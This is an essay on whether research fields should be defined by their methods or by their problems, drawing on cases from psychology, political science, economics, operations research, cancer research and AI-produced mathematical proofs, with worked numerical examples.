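Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their actions or experiences conflict with their beliefs. In an early study, the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues observed a doomsday cult from the inside to see what its members would do when the world failed to end. In 1959, Festinger and James Carlsmith paid students to tell someone that a boring task had been interesting. The students who got $1 later rated the task more enjoyable than those who got $20, apparently because a dollar was too little to justify the lie, so they persuaded themselves that they had enjoyed it.

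*The pitfalls of a tool-based science* (McKnight, Johns and colleagues, 2010) describes how psychologists who studied dissonance in initiations, punishments and difficult decisions developed a few accepted routines. In one, introductory psychology students write an essay in favour of raising tuition fees. McKnight and colleagues think this exercise has become almost interchangeable with dissonance itself, and that researchers have confined the phenomenon to a situation that hardly exists outside a laboratory.

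The routine is popular because students are easy to recruit, assistants already know the procedure, and psychologists can compare the results with earlier ones. McKnight and colleagues accept that science needs routines for replication, but they object that this one starts to determine which questions psychologists ask. A graduate student who wonders how smokers live with the knowledge that smoking kills would have to design a new study and defend it to reviewers, which is much harder than varying the essay.

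They also claim that tool-based research has slowed psychology down, and that psychologists made more significant contributions before about 1980. Their evidence is thin, consisting mainly of a list of famous early findings and a challenge to the reader to name an area of psychology that has revolutionised the field in the last hundred years. Such a list leaves out the early research that failed and was forgotten.

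### Restating a question until the tool fits

Political scientists who use rational choice theory apply the economists' assumption of maximisation to voters, politicians and officials. Green and Shapiro's *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994) says that much of this work is method-driven, meaning that it puts theory before phenomena, and that this is partly to blame for its defects (quoted by the blogger Milan in *Method-driven versus problem-driven*). Shapiro's *Problems, methods, and theories in the study of politics* (2004) adds that method-driven research leads scholars to misuse data and to construct problems in self-serving ways.

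Voter turnout, one of the topics in the 1994 book, shows how scholars can reconstruct a problem. In the simplest version of the theory, a person votes if

pB > C

where p is the chance that one vote decides the election, B is what the person gains if the preferred candidate wins, and C is the cost of voting in time and trouble. If p is one in ten million and B is worth $10,000, then pB is a tenth of a cent. Even a short walk to the polling station costs more than that, so almost nobody should vote. In American presidential elections, more than half of eligible citizens usually do.

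In 1968 William Riker and Peter Ordeshook added a term, D, for the satisfaction of voting itself, such as the feeling of having done one's duty. A person now votes if

pB + D > C

The theory fits the facts again, but since pB is almost zero, it amounts to little more than the claim that people vote when they prefer voting to staying at home. Political scientists had asked why people vote. The revised theory redescribes voting as another case of maximisation, but doesn't explain where the sense of duty comes from or why some people have more of it than others.

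Rational choice scholars had several replies. Bernard Grofman argued that they should use the theory to predict changes in turnout rather than its level. If people's sense of duty to vote stays the same, some should stay home when voting becomes harder, and some should come out when the contest is closer because each vote is more likely to decide it. Turnout does tend to be lower where registering is difficult and higher when the result is in doubt. Grofman's argument works well for registration but is less convincing for close contests, because the chance that one vote decides a large election is still tiny, and the parties may be raising turnout by campaigning harder. Dennis Chong pointed out that Green and Shapiro had no better theory to offer.

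Peter John reports another reply in a 2012 textbook, which a reader of Milan's page quotes. Modellers concede that some formal models are too abstract, but say that they now pay much more attention to testing them, including at an annual workshop that began in 2001. They also argue that researchers who use a formal theory have to state their assumptions, which makes it harder to adjust an explanation quietly after seeing the results. John admits that people can also adjust formal theories to fit the results. Riker and Ordeshook made their adjustment openly, but stating the assumption explicitly did not make it any easier to test.

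Many critics of the book made the more general point that all empirical research depends on theory. High turnout is a puzzle only to someone who already expects people to weigh the burdens of voting against the benefits. Shapiro largely accepts this, but he denies that it excuses method-driven research. He argues that if theory shapes what scholars see as a problem, they should examine how each research programme defines its problems and suggest alternatives. He and Green recommend starting with a problem in the world, studying earlier attempts at it, and only then deciding what a new study could add.

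Green later used field experiments to study turnout. Before a primary election in Michigan in 2006, Alan Gerber, Green and Christopher Larimer sent some households a letter listing which of their neighbours had voted in the past, and promising an updated list after the election. About 38% of the people who got this letter voted, compared with 30% of those who got no letter. This suggests that D, the duty term in models of voting, at least partly reflects concern about what the neighbours think. Field experiments have since become popular in political science, and scholars can choose questions to suit an experiment as easily as they can choose them to suit a model.

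### Rewarding technical skill

The economist George Akerlof argues in *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (2020) that his profession rewards "hard" research more than "soft", where "hard" means roughly "precise", as in physics. As a result, he says, economists neglect important topics that are difficult to study precisely.

A field could neglect important topics without anyone intending it. Suppose a journal marks each paper out of ten for importance and for hardness, then takes a weighted average, with weight w on hardness and 1 − w on importance. A paper about how a town loses trust in its banks gets 9 for importance and 3 for hardness, so it scores 9 − 6w. A refinement of a pricing model gets 4 and 8, so it scores 4 + 4w. The refinement scores higher whenever w is above one half. An economist who can foresee this will write about pricing, so the journal never receives a paper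 about trust to reject.

This makes Akerlof's claim hard to check. Someone could count the papers on trust in banks, but would then have to decide how many there should have been.

Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars explained how a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers. Two journals rejected it as trivial and a third as too general to be right before a fourth published it. In 2001 it helped him win a share of the Nobel prize. One paper's rejections don't establish a general bias, and this paper did get published. But calling a correct and original argument trivial suggests that the referees wanted it to be technically harder.

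Akerlof wants economists to re-examine how they publish and promote people, and to tolerate a wider range of methods. Doing so would weaken the emphasis on hardness, which gives unknown authors some protection from referees' tastes, since two referees who disagree about whether a topic matters can still agree about whether a proof is valid.

McKnight and colleagues describe reviewers who insist on a method that has nothing to do with the question. Reviewers criticized one researcher for not including a placebo in a study that compared a new treatment with the standard one. A placebo would have shown whether the new treatment was better than nothing, which was not his question. They criticized another for leaving a power analysis out of a grant proposal. A power analysis estimates how likely a significance test is to detect a real effect, and he was planning a Bayesian analysis with no such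 test. McKnight and colleagues say they have received about a hundred complaints like these, but the complaints came from authors with a grievance, so the number shows little about how often reviewers are wrong.

Machine learning researchers have made the same complaint about their own field. In 2012 Kiri Wagstaff, a computer scientist at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, examined 152 papers from the previous year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Only one of the 148 that reported experiments interpreted its results in terms of the subject the data came from. Many researchers tested their algorithms on the same public datasets, including one that labels mushrooms as edible or poisonous. An algorithm that classified 95% of the mushrooms correctly might compare well with other algorithms but would still be too unreliable for deciding which mushrooms to eat.

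Twelve years later David Rolnick and colleagues argued that reviewing, hiring and teaching in machine learning still held back research that begins with an application. They thought the field was missing new methods as a result, because awkward practical requirements can force researchers to invent them. Satellite images, for example, often record kinds of light that ordinary photographs do not, so adapting a method designed for photographs may waste much of the information.

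### Operations research after the war

Operations research, called operational research in Britain, began with problems and acquired its methods later. *The futures of OR* (Pidd, 2001) traces it to the late 1930s, when Britain was preparing for war. Distinguished physical scientists joined the military effort but refused to design better gadgets and studied tactics instead.

Patrick Blackett's group at the Admiralty used careful records and some school geometry to advise on how many merchant ships should cross the Atlantic together. The group found that large convoys lost a smaller share of their ships than small ones. The submarines that got through seemed to sink about as many ships whatever the size of the convoy. Large convoys were also easier to guard, because the escorts patrolled the edge. A convoy with four times as many ships covers four times the area but has only twice the perimeter,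 so it needs roughly twice as many escorts.

By the mid-1960s operations research was well established in American universities and companies. Russell Ackoff, who had helped to found its academic programmes and professional societies, argued in *The Future of Operational Research is Past* (1979) that its decline began then. In passages that McGee's Musings' *Emergence, reverence, and irrelevance* (2003) quotes, he says that academics who had never practised operations research taught most of the American courses. He adds that people came to identify the field with mathematical models and algorithms rather than with the ability to formulate a manager's problem, solve it and keep the solution working. After two decades in which problems had determined the nature of the field, its techniques came to determine which problems it took on. Pidd quotes his charge that practitioners "sought, selected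 and distorted" problems to apply their favourite techniques.

Linear programming is a good example of such a technique. A factory makes amounts x₁, …, xₙ of n products, which earn profits of c₁, …, cₙ per unit. The analyst looks for the amounts that maximise

c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

without exceeding the available labour, machine time and materials, each of which gives a limit of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. If the manager knows these numbers, a computer can find the best plan, and the savings may be large. But suppose the sales director wants a wide range of products, the production manager wants long runs of a few, and the workers expect layoffs whichever of them wins. Ackoff called a tangle like this a "mess". An analyst can still get a linear programme out of it by adopting one director's objective and treating everyone else's behaviour as fixed. The computer will then find an optimal plan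 for a company that doesn't exist.

Ackoff eventually left operations research. According to a biography from INFORMS, the American professional society, he became disillusioned as mathematical methodology increasingly defined the field, and turned to what he called Social Systems Science. An INFORMS obituary (2009) quotes his own account from 1987: "I did not abandon it; it abandoned me". He took his work on messes to a new group at the University of Pennsylvania. Departures like his can narrow a field's definition, because the people who stay are more likely to be happy with the tools.

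In *Doing Something About the Future*, Rolfe Tomlinson (1980), who worked for Britain's National Coal Board, argues that Ackoff and others like him misjudged the field because they looked at its papers and books, when teams inside companies and government did most of the work. In the successful British teams he knew, the analysts belonged to the management team. They and the manager kept revising their idea of the problem together. If the analysts had taken the problem away to solve it, the manager's idea of it would have changed by the time they came back.

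Tomlinson also defends teaching students more mathematics than they will use, if it helps them understand how systems behave. His example is the theory of queues. In the simplest model, customers arrive at random, one server deals with them, and service times vary randomly too. If the server is busy for a fraction ρ of the time, the average number of customers present is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

In the simplest queueing model with one server, an average of 4 customers are waiting or being served when the server is busy 80% of the time, 9 at 90% and 19 at 95%. A clinic manager who has seen these figures will be wary of plans to keep every doctor fully occupied, even if she never does the calculation again.

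Some evidence supports Tomlinson's account of practice. Britain's Operational Research Society set up a commission in 1983 to study the state of the profession. According to Pidd, the practitioners it surveyed made little explicit use of the traditional mathematical techniques, although they often used statistics and other quantitative approaches. The commission counted as operational research whatever practitioners called by that name, so it may have missed people who did similar work under another title. Its finding also gives Ackoff some support. If practitioners rarely needed the techniques, academics may have been developing them for problems other than the ones practitioners faced.

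Tomlinson tells a story that also supports Ackoff's argument. When several countries founded an institute near Vienna in 1972 to study complex decisions, the British wanted its name to include "operational research". The other members rejected the term because it had such a narrow meaning outside Britain, and the founders settled on "applied systems analysis".

Twenty years later, Pidd's verdict on Ackoff's forecast was "yes—no". He thought Ackoff was right that messes needed a different approach. British researchers had developed one, soft operational research, which helps people with conflicting aims think through a decision together. But Ackoff was probably wrong to expect so little from advanced mathematics, and Pidd's counterexample is dynamic pricing. Suppose an airline can sell its last seat today for £120 or keep it for a business traveller who may pay £300. It should keep the seat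 if the chance that such a traveller turns up is above 120/300, or 40%. Airlines need very large models to apply this reasoning to thousands of connected flights, and these pricing decisions matter a great deal to them.

Employers still wanted operations research skills. Pidd's students went into banking, railways, health and manufacturing, mostly under job titles such as business analyst. The British and American societies, with about 3,000 and 10,000 members respectively, had not grown significantly in twenty years. *Changing the Future of Operations Research* (1979) had warned that the field might lose its identity and be absorbed by others. That warning proved closer to the truth than Ackoff's claim that the field was dead. In an INFORMS column (2010), an analyst recalls challenging Ackoff for having declared it dead three times, at ten-year intervals.

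### Problems that new tools opened up

Critics of fields defined by their methods focus on the problems that researchers ignored because their tools did not fit. New tools have also let researchers answer questions that nobody could study before, including some that nobody had thought of.

Krauss (2026), in *Discovery tools*, examined all 533 discoveries that won Nobel prizes in science between 1901 and 2022, and classified 149 (28%) as methods or tools. He also identified ten central tools that each led to at least four later prizewinning discoveries. They include X-ray diffraction, the electron microscope and PCR, a technique for making millions of copies of a small sample of DNA. PCR contributed to ten major discoveries. Krauss (2025), in *New scientific fields are triggered by powerful new methods*, traced the origins of more than 350 fields and found that they consistently began with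 a new method or tool. About a quarter of these fields, including X-ray crystallography and econometrics, consist of studying or using that method.

*Redefining the scientific method* reports that scientists used statistical methods in 62% of all major discoveries. Tools seem to matter even when discoverers credit luck. *Predictable serendipity* (2026) covers more than 750 major discoveries. About one in six involved a reported moment of serendipity, which commonly followed the first use of a powerful new tool. For example, people using an improved microscope discovered cells without looking for them.

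These findings suggest an argument for method-defined fields. Suppose a tool costs F to develop and would save s for each of n groups of researchers working on different problems. The tool is worth developing if ns is greater than F, but a group that cares only about its own problem will develop it only if s is greater than F. If F is 100, s is 10 and n is 30, the tool would save 300 in total, but no group would build it. A method-defined field can build it, because its members earn recognition for the tool itself. They also refine it, train people to use it and warn others about its errors. They don't need to know in advance what it will be good for. Charles Townes had no specific application in mind when he built the maser, which soon led to the laser. On this view, neglecting some problems is a consequence of having statisticians and crystallographers who can help researchers in other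 fields.

Krauss's ten tools only partly fit the argument. Most were cheap to invent: Kary Mullis developed PCR for less than a few hundred dollars, and Ernest Lawrence's first working particle accelerator cost about $25 in 1929. The inventors had also generally run into the limits of an existing tool in their own research, so they had a reason to build a better one even without help from a field devoted to methods. Eight of the ten had trained in more than one field. The argument applies better after the invention, when somebody has to improve the tool and teach it to people in other fields, and when some tools, such as accelerators, become far more expensive.

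Because Krauss studied successes, the evidence also can't show how often attempts to develop a method succeed. The 149 prizewinning methods might have come from 1,500 serious attempts or from 150,000. The figure of 62% for statistics is likewise hard to interpret without knowing how many unremarkable studies used statistics too. And the problems that scientists ignored for lack of a tool, the omissions Akerlof describes, produced no discoveries, so even a complete list of discoveries made with tools would leave them out.

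Krauss's evidence is about new tools, whereas Ackoff and McKnight and colleagues complained about old ones. Theodor Svedberg invented the ultracentrifuge because the ultramicroscope was not good enough for studying small particles. Arne Tiselius then developed electrophoresis, which separates molecules with an electric field, partly because of the ultracentrifuge's limits. Ackoff's analysts, by contrast, kept the tool they had and changed the problem instead.

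## What fields defined by their problems lack

Ackoff's analysts were colleagues because they shared a tool, so they could keep it and change the problem. In a field defined by its problems, they would have had to keep the problem and change the tool. Such a field lacks some things that a shared toolkit provides. Its members may have no agreed way to judge one another's work, and they depend on whoever chooses the problems. Researchers who follow a problem into unfamiliar areas tend to have less success there, at least by the usual measures. A problem can also attract funding long before anyone has a tool that works on it, and a famous list of problems can come to matter more than the reason for solving them.

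### Judging work without a common method

Political scientists argued about this at a conference at Yale in 2002. In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the resulting 2004 book, Shapiro, Smith and Masoud ask whether a political scientist should first choose a problem or a method. Some critics they describe think problem-driven scholars offer little that is more rigorous than the best journalism and history. These critics want political scientists to develop better methods first and, for now, to study only what those methods can handle. Shapiro and his co-editors themselves worry that a problem-driven approach might lead to "a kind of disciplinary chaos", with no way to compare one scholar's theory with another's.

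Two studies of democracy that the book discusses show how this could happen. Adam Przeworski and colleagues compared many countries statistically to see how democracy relates to economic growth. They counted a country as democratic if it held competitive elections. Lisa Wedeen studied gatherings in Yemen where men chew qat, a mild narcotic, and talk. She argued that these are a form of political participation that no study of elections can capture. A statistician may ask how Wedeen chose the gatherings, and Wedeen may ask why anyone should equate democracy with elections. Both questions are reasonable, but answering them would not tell a journal editor which study is better.

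One answer is that the problem itself supplies the standard. The philosopher Karl Popper held that the search for knowledge starts with problems rather than observations, because people need a question before they know what to observe. Eidlin (2011) develops this into advice for political scientists in *The Method of Problems versus the Method of Topics*. He defines an intellectual problem as a contradiction among our beliefs or between our beliefs and what we observe. "Anti-poverty policy" is only a topic, because it names an area to cover without identifying anything that needs explaining. Robert Michels's 1911 observation that leaders dominated socialist parties about as much as conservative ones does present a problem, because it contradicts the expectation that socialists would run their parties democratically.

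A good explanation has to remove the contradiction, whatever method produced it. Suppose someone proposes that socialist workers left decisions to their leaders because they had no time for meetings. A historian could check the attendance lists, and a statistician could compare parties whose members worked shorter hours. Either might show the explanation is wrong. Eidlin thinks scholars with different assumptions can test their ideas this way as long as they all accept that reality exists independently of those assumptions. He concedes that no test is final, because every observation involves some interpretation.

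Eidlin's answer works well for a puzzle as narrow as Michels's, but problem-defined fields usually form around something broader. Eidlin separates practical problems from intellectual ones. Cancer deaths are a terrible practical problem, but they aren't contradictory, so someone has to find the puzzle in them. A geneticist and an epidemiologist will probably find different puzzles. Shapiro also concedes, in his chapter of the book, that scholars who agree on a problem may still describe it differently, and he doubts that any single standard could decide between their descriptions.

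Samii (2023), in *Methodologies for “Political Science as Problem Solving”*, starts from practical problems, which he defines as things that are morally wrong in the world. He divides research on them into three stages and gives each its own standard:

1. Researchers establish that the problem exists and how serious it is, which takes a moral argument and good measurements. If a new law makes voting harder, for example, turnout may stay the same because determined people spend longer in the queue. A researcher who measured only turnout would miss the harm.
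2. They look for the causes that keep the problem going. Samii gives priority to causes that someone could change, even if other causes explain more of the variation.
3. They test a remedy, ideally in a randomised trial that is large enough to detect the smallest improvement worth having.

The third stage shows most clearly how a problem can set a standard. Suppose a city where about half the residents vote wants to test a reminder letter. By the usual statistical conventions, the group that gets the letter and the group that doesn't each need about

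4 / d²

people, where d is the smallest rise in turnout that would justify the cost. If the letters are worth sending only for a rise of five percentage points, d is 0.05 and each group needs 1,600 people. If a rise of two points would be enough, each group needs 10,000. The formula comes from statistics, but no statistician can work out d without knowing what the letters cost and how much the city values a vote.

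Samii's scheme does not cover a whole field. He leaves out qualitative research because it is beyond his expertise, and he accepts that nobody can run an ordinary randomised trial of peace settlements in civil wars. Most of the skills he lists come from existing toolkits, so someone still has to know enough statistics to tell whether a trial was sound. Rudra Sil, another contributor to the 2004 book, would let groups of researchers keep their own methods and standards while more eclectic scholars combine their findings. That seems workable in a field as large as political science, but a small new field may struggle to find even two competent referees for each method its members use.

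### Who chooses the problems

Anne Norton objects to problem-driven research for a different reason. According to Shapiro and colleagues, she argues that scholars who see themselves as solving social problems often end up serving governments and corporations. She examines colonialism, reconstruction after the American Civil War, and the Cold War, and finds that scholars who took up the major issues of their time easily came to make domination look legitimate. She also thinks problem-solvers are arrogant, because they assume they can control how other people will use their work.

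Suppose the workers at a mine keep going on strike. The owners may pay for research into preventing strikes, while the miners would rather have research into why the roof keeps collapsing. Because the owners have the research budget, a field of "industrial peace" could grow up around their problem, and its researchers could do excellent work for decades without making mine roofs any safer.

Other chapters in the book describe real cases. Frances Fox Piven argues that politicians in the debates over American welfare reform under President Clinton used social science mainly to justify cuts they already wanted. She says researchers rushed out flawed studies to help them, and those who disagreed were marginalised. Adolph Reed shows that the people who define a problem need not be in government. In his account, scholars of black politics had long accepted black elites' view that black Americans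 had unified interests, which enlightened leaders could best serve. They therefore paid little attention to disagreements among black Americans, or to whether those leaders were accountable to anyone.

A field can keep its choice of problems after the circumstances that made it reasonable have changed. Rogers Smith complains that American political scientists still divide their field into American politics, comparative politics and international relations, a division that suited the Cold War. He thinks they therefore give too little attention to questions of political identity and membership, such as how people come to belong to a nation.

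Samii's first stage partly answers Norton, because it requires researchers to argue openly that something is wrong and to persuade sceptics who think it doesn't matter. In the mining example, they would have to explain why a strike deserves more attention than a roof fall, which would be embarrassing. The answer is only partial because the miners would still have no research budget.

An analyst who chooses the method first faces the same difficulty, because using a linear programme still means adopting somebody's objective. Norton accepts much of the case against method-driven research and says blind commitment to a method leads to "proselytizing, imperialism, and coercive assimilation". She would prefer scholars to practise what the philosopher Jürgen Habermas called world disclosure, which includes describing political life and questioning accepted stories about it.

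Reed's chapter is a good example of such questioning, but it also addresses the problem of whether leaders who claim to speak for a group answer to its members. So his work supports asking who defined a problem more than it supports giving up on problems. Giving up would also harm people. For example, colonial governments wanted malaria research partly to protect their soldiers and officials, but scientists who refused to help for that reason would also have failed everyone else who caught the disease.

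### Following a problem into another field

A researcher who puts the problem first will sometimes have to leave the area where she trained. Ryan Hill and colleagues estimated what such moves cost in *The pivot penalty in research*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and covers more than 25 million papers as well as patents. For each paper, they compared the journals it cited with the journals its author had cited in the previous few years. If **a** lists how often the author cited each journal before, and **b** lists how often the new paper cites each one, the size of the pivot is

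1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

The pivot is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions as before, and 1 if the author cites none of the same journals. Suppose an author used to cite one physics journal and one chemistry journal equally, and now cites the chemistry journal and a biology journal equally. Then **a** is (1, 1, 0), **b** is (0, 1, 1), and the pivot is 0.5.

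Hill and colleagues found that about 7% of the papers with the smallest pivots were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with about 2% of those with the largest. The penalty for larger pivots has grown over the past five decades, and it appears in nearly every field, both for teams and for people working alone.

The moves may not have caused all of this difference. People may change direction because their old work was going badly, or weaker researchers may change direction more often. To address the second possibility, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person and still found a penalty. They also studied researchers who had built on other people's papers that journals later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that was not their fault. These researchers moved further than similar colleagues and lost impact. When many scientists turned to the virus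 during the COVID-19 pandemic, those whose earlier work was further from it again had less impact.

This evidence makes selection unlikely to explain the whole penalty, but citations are still an awkward measure of progress on a problem. A physicist who designs a better hospital ventilation system may save lives and get few citations, partly because she doesn't know the people who publish in medical journals. The averages also include researchers who moved for many different reasons, and those who moved because their tools suited a problem may have done better than the rest.

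Money is another obstacle. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds fundamental research in every discipline. Applicants chose from 1,238 codes for fields of research and gave each code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues turned these into a score, D, from 0 for a proposal in a single field to 1 for one spread evenly across very distant fields. A project by biologists and artists would score higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. Their fitted line for the probability of funding is

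1 / (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403D))

which falls from about 20% when D is 0 to about 15% when D is 1.

More interdisciplinary proposals still did worse when the analysis accounted for the type of university, the number of investigators and the main research field. Proposals in nearly every field did worse as they became more interdisciplinary, which averaging between fields would not explain. If historians, say, did worse only because they teamed up with people from a less successful field, those partners should have done better.

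Bromham and colleagues could not measure the proposals' quality independently, and they say that interdisciplinary ones may differ in average quality. Such projects take time to organise, and a plan that combines several perspectives may lack focus. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, puts more of the blame on reviewers, who may know their own disciplines well but have little idea how to judge a plan for combining them. Any bias could be larger than the gap in success rates, because applicants who expect a hostile panel may submit only their best interdisciplinary ideas, which should succeed more often than average under fair reviewers. Sending the same proposals to two kinds of panel would help to separate these explanations.

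A field defined by its problem can create its own journals and grants, so that more of its work is judged by reviewers who care about the problem. It can do much less to reduce how much newcomers have to learn. A physicist who moves into hospital ventilation, for example, still has to learn how infections spread.

### Funding a problem before any tool works on it

In December 1971 President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which gave the National Cancer Institute more independence and authorised roughly $1.6 billion over three years. Some campaigners had hoped for a cure by 1976, the country's bicentennial. The molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to cure cancer at that time to attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity.

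Spiegelman's warning was sound. Viruses were known to cause tumours in chickens and mice, so the institute had been spending heavily on a search for viruses that caused cancer in people. Researchers eventually found some important ones, but most human cancers turned out to have other causes. Doctors made progress against a few cancers, such as childhood leukaemia, but the overall American death rate from cancer, adjusted for an ageing population, did not begin its long fall until the early 1990s. Much of that fall came from people smoking less.

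The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied how cancer researchers found questions they could work on. In a 1987 article, *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research*, she argued that a problem is doable when scientists can make three levels of work fit together. The experiment has to work at the bench, the laboratory needs the staff, equipment and money to carry it out, and people outside the laboratory, such as funders and other scientists, have to want the result. In 1971, the question "What causes cancer?" had plenty of support outside the laboratory, but nobody could turn it into an experiment they could start right away.

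Fujimura thought that a package of a theory and a set of techniques changed this. The theory was that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer if they change in certain ways. Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues had given it strong support in 1976, when they reported that normal birds carry a gene closely related to the one that enables a chicken virus to cause tumours. The techniques, called recombinant DNA, let scientists cut out genes, copy them and compare them. A graduate student could now take DNA from a tumour, look for an altered gene and have something to publish before her funding ran out. So many laboratories adopted the package in the 1980s that Fujimura called the trend a bandwagon. Geneticists, virologists and biochemists could all use the package without giving up their own specialities.

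Recombinant DNA came largely from research on bacteria and the viruses that infect them, so Congress could not have obtained it simply by naming cancer as the goal. But cancer funding had supported much of the research on tumour viruses that led to the theory, and the 1971 act helped to build cancer centres and train scientists who were ready to use the new techniques. Nobody knows what American biologists would have discovered with the same money and no instructions, so it is hard to say whether the act sped up the theory and the techniques or only supported scientists until they arrived.

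The package also determined which parts of the problem researchers took up. A laboratory could look for altered genes in a lung tumour much more easily than it could find out how to stop people smoking, even though smoking caused most lung cancer. A field can therefore define itself by a problem and still work mainly on the parts that its newest tool makes "doable", in Fujimura's term. The search for altered genes did help some patients. In 2001 American regulators approved imatinib, a drug that blocks the protein made by an abnormal gene in one form of leukaemia. The disease had usually been fatal, but imatinib allowed most patients to live with it for many years.

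### When a list of problems replaces its purpose

Mathematics is defined partly by its method, proof, but mathematicians have long used famous unsolved problems to guide and measure their work. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven of these problems and offered a million dollars for solving each.

That year the Cambridge mathematician Timothy Gowers published an essay called *The Two Cultures of Mathematics*. Summarising it in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) writes that some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, while others mainly want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He places most people somewhere in between.

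One of the essay's examples is a proof by Paul Erdős. Applied to a party of 32 people, it shows that the party need not include ten people who all know one another or ten who are all strangers to one another. Suppose we toss a coin for each pair to decide whether they know each other. Any ten people make 45 pairs, so the chance that all their tosses come out the same way is 2/2⁴⁵. There are 64,512,240 ways to choose ten people from 32. Multiplying the two numbers shows that the chance of finding even one such group is less than four in a million, so parties without one must exist.

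Few people need the answer to the question about the party. Erdős's proof matters because mathematicians have reused its central idea, that a random choice can show that something exists, on a wide range of other questions. If a computer had printed a list of who should know whom, it would have answered the party question without giving anyone that idea.

This difference became urgent on 8 September 2026, when OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem, which is on the Clay list, asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, and the answer is that they can. The work took 88 hours and thousands of AI agents, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*. Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* reports that the paper is 166 pages long but contains little of the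 explanation that mathematicians usually provide.

Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major open problems in many areas of mathematics. The full text, available in Romanian in Digi24's *Cei mai mari 25 de matematicieni ai lumii avertizează asupra amenințării AI*, explains that famous problems used to be good landmarks because solving one had always required new ideas and methods, which other mathematicians then studied at length. The medallists call problem-solving "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and argue that companies harm mathematics by treating the problems as a benchmark.

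In November, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which left an even larger gap between answer and understanding. The proof is about 250,000 pages long, according to Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”*. Reading it at 40 pages a day would take 17 years, so human mathematicians will need a while to check whether it is correct. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, argue that even a formally certified answer does not really solve a mathematical problem until there is a proof people can understand and use.

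Gowers agreed with much of the declaration but did not sign it, because he didn't want to tell a large share of mathematicians, himself included, that they were wrong to care most about solving problems. He agrees that people learn from problems they fail to solve. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, and started with the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences of 7, 19, 37 and 61. The differences between those are 12, 18 and 24, and the next differences are both 6. He found a similar pattern for higher powers. This didn't prove the theorem, but it helped him understand polynomials when he studied them later.

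Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains two sharper criticisms. In one, Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, which takes up thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. He thinks computer-checked machine proofs will give mathematicians more results to use in the same way. He is right that a mathematician can build on a result without understanding its proof, but somebody had to understand each part of the classification to write it, while some new proofs can now be produced without anyone understanding them.

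M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the goal but says the medallists should have looked harder at their own profession. Universities have judged mathematicians by their publications for decades, and he finds it strange to blame machines for becoming very good at what universities reward. A mathematician with 45 years in the subject similarly writes in the Nautilus article that over the past century the profession came to give solutions and proofs more prestige than understanding. If so, solving the listed problems had begun to replace understanding as the goal long before AI could solve any of them. This did less damage while solving a great problem required understanding something new. In October Terence Tao, one of the medallists, said that further "blind optimization" of problem-solving had become actively harmful, according to *As AI solves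 complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

A drug that cured pancreatic cancer would be valuable even if nobody could explain how it worked, because patients want to survive and the explanation could come later. The greater risk for oncologists is being misled by the measurements they use to judge progress. Trials often report whether a drug shrinks tumours, because that takes much less time to find out than whether patients live longer, but some drugs that shrink tumours do not prolong life.

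## How mismatched problems and tools waste research effort

Researchers may neglect an important problem because they stick to their tools, or they may all rush to it and make no progress. Both can be signs of a mismatch, in which the people working on a problem lack the tools that would help most, while the people with those tools work on something else. The loss is unrealised value, the difference between what researchers would achieve if they were matched to problems in the best possible way and what they actually achieve. Nobody can measure this difference directly for a real field, so it helps to start with invented numbers.

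### Three groups and three problems

Three research groups can each spend the coming year on one of three problems. The table gives the value of solving each problem and each group's chance of solving it within the year. The figures are made up.

| | Problem A (worth 10) | Problem B (worth 30) | Problem C (worth 100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Group 2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
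| Group 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.10 |

The groups succeed or fail independently, and a second solution to the same problem adds nothing. If groups with chances p and q both work on a problem worth v, the expected value is therefore

v × [1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)]

because (1 − p)(1 − q) is the chance that both fail.

Suppose each group goes where its tools work best. Groups 1 and 2 choose A, and group 3 chooses B:

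10 × [1 − 0.4 × 0.3] + 30 × 0.4 = 8.8 + 12 = 20.8

Nobody works on problem C, and group 1 adds only 1.8 to the 7 that group 2 would produce on problem A by itself.

Now suppose all three groups go to the most valuable problem:

100 × [1 − 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90] = 16.2

This is worse, even though C is worth ten times as much as A. There is an 84% chance that the year ends with nothing solved.

The best of the 27 possible matchings sends group 1 to B, group 2 to A and group 3 to C:

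30 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.7 + 100 × 0.10 = 15 + 7 + 10 = 32

The unrealised value is 11.2 if the groups follow their tools and 15.8 if they all follow the most valuable problem.

These results depend heavily on how much C matters. If C is worth 300, following the problem is almost as good as the best matching:

| Matching | C worth 100 | C worth 300 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each group follows its tools | 20.8 | 20.8 |
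| All three groups work on C | 16.2 | 48.6 |
| Group 1 on B, group 2 on A, group 3 on C | 32 | 52 |

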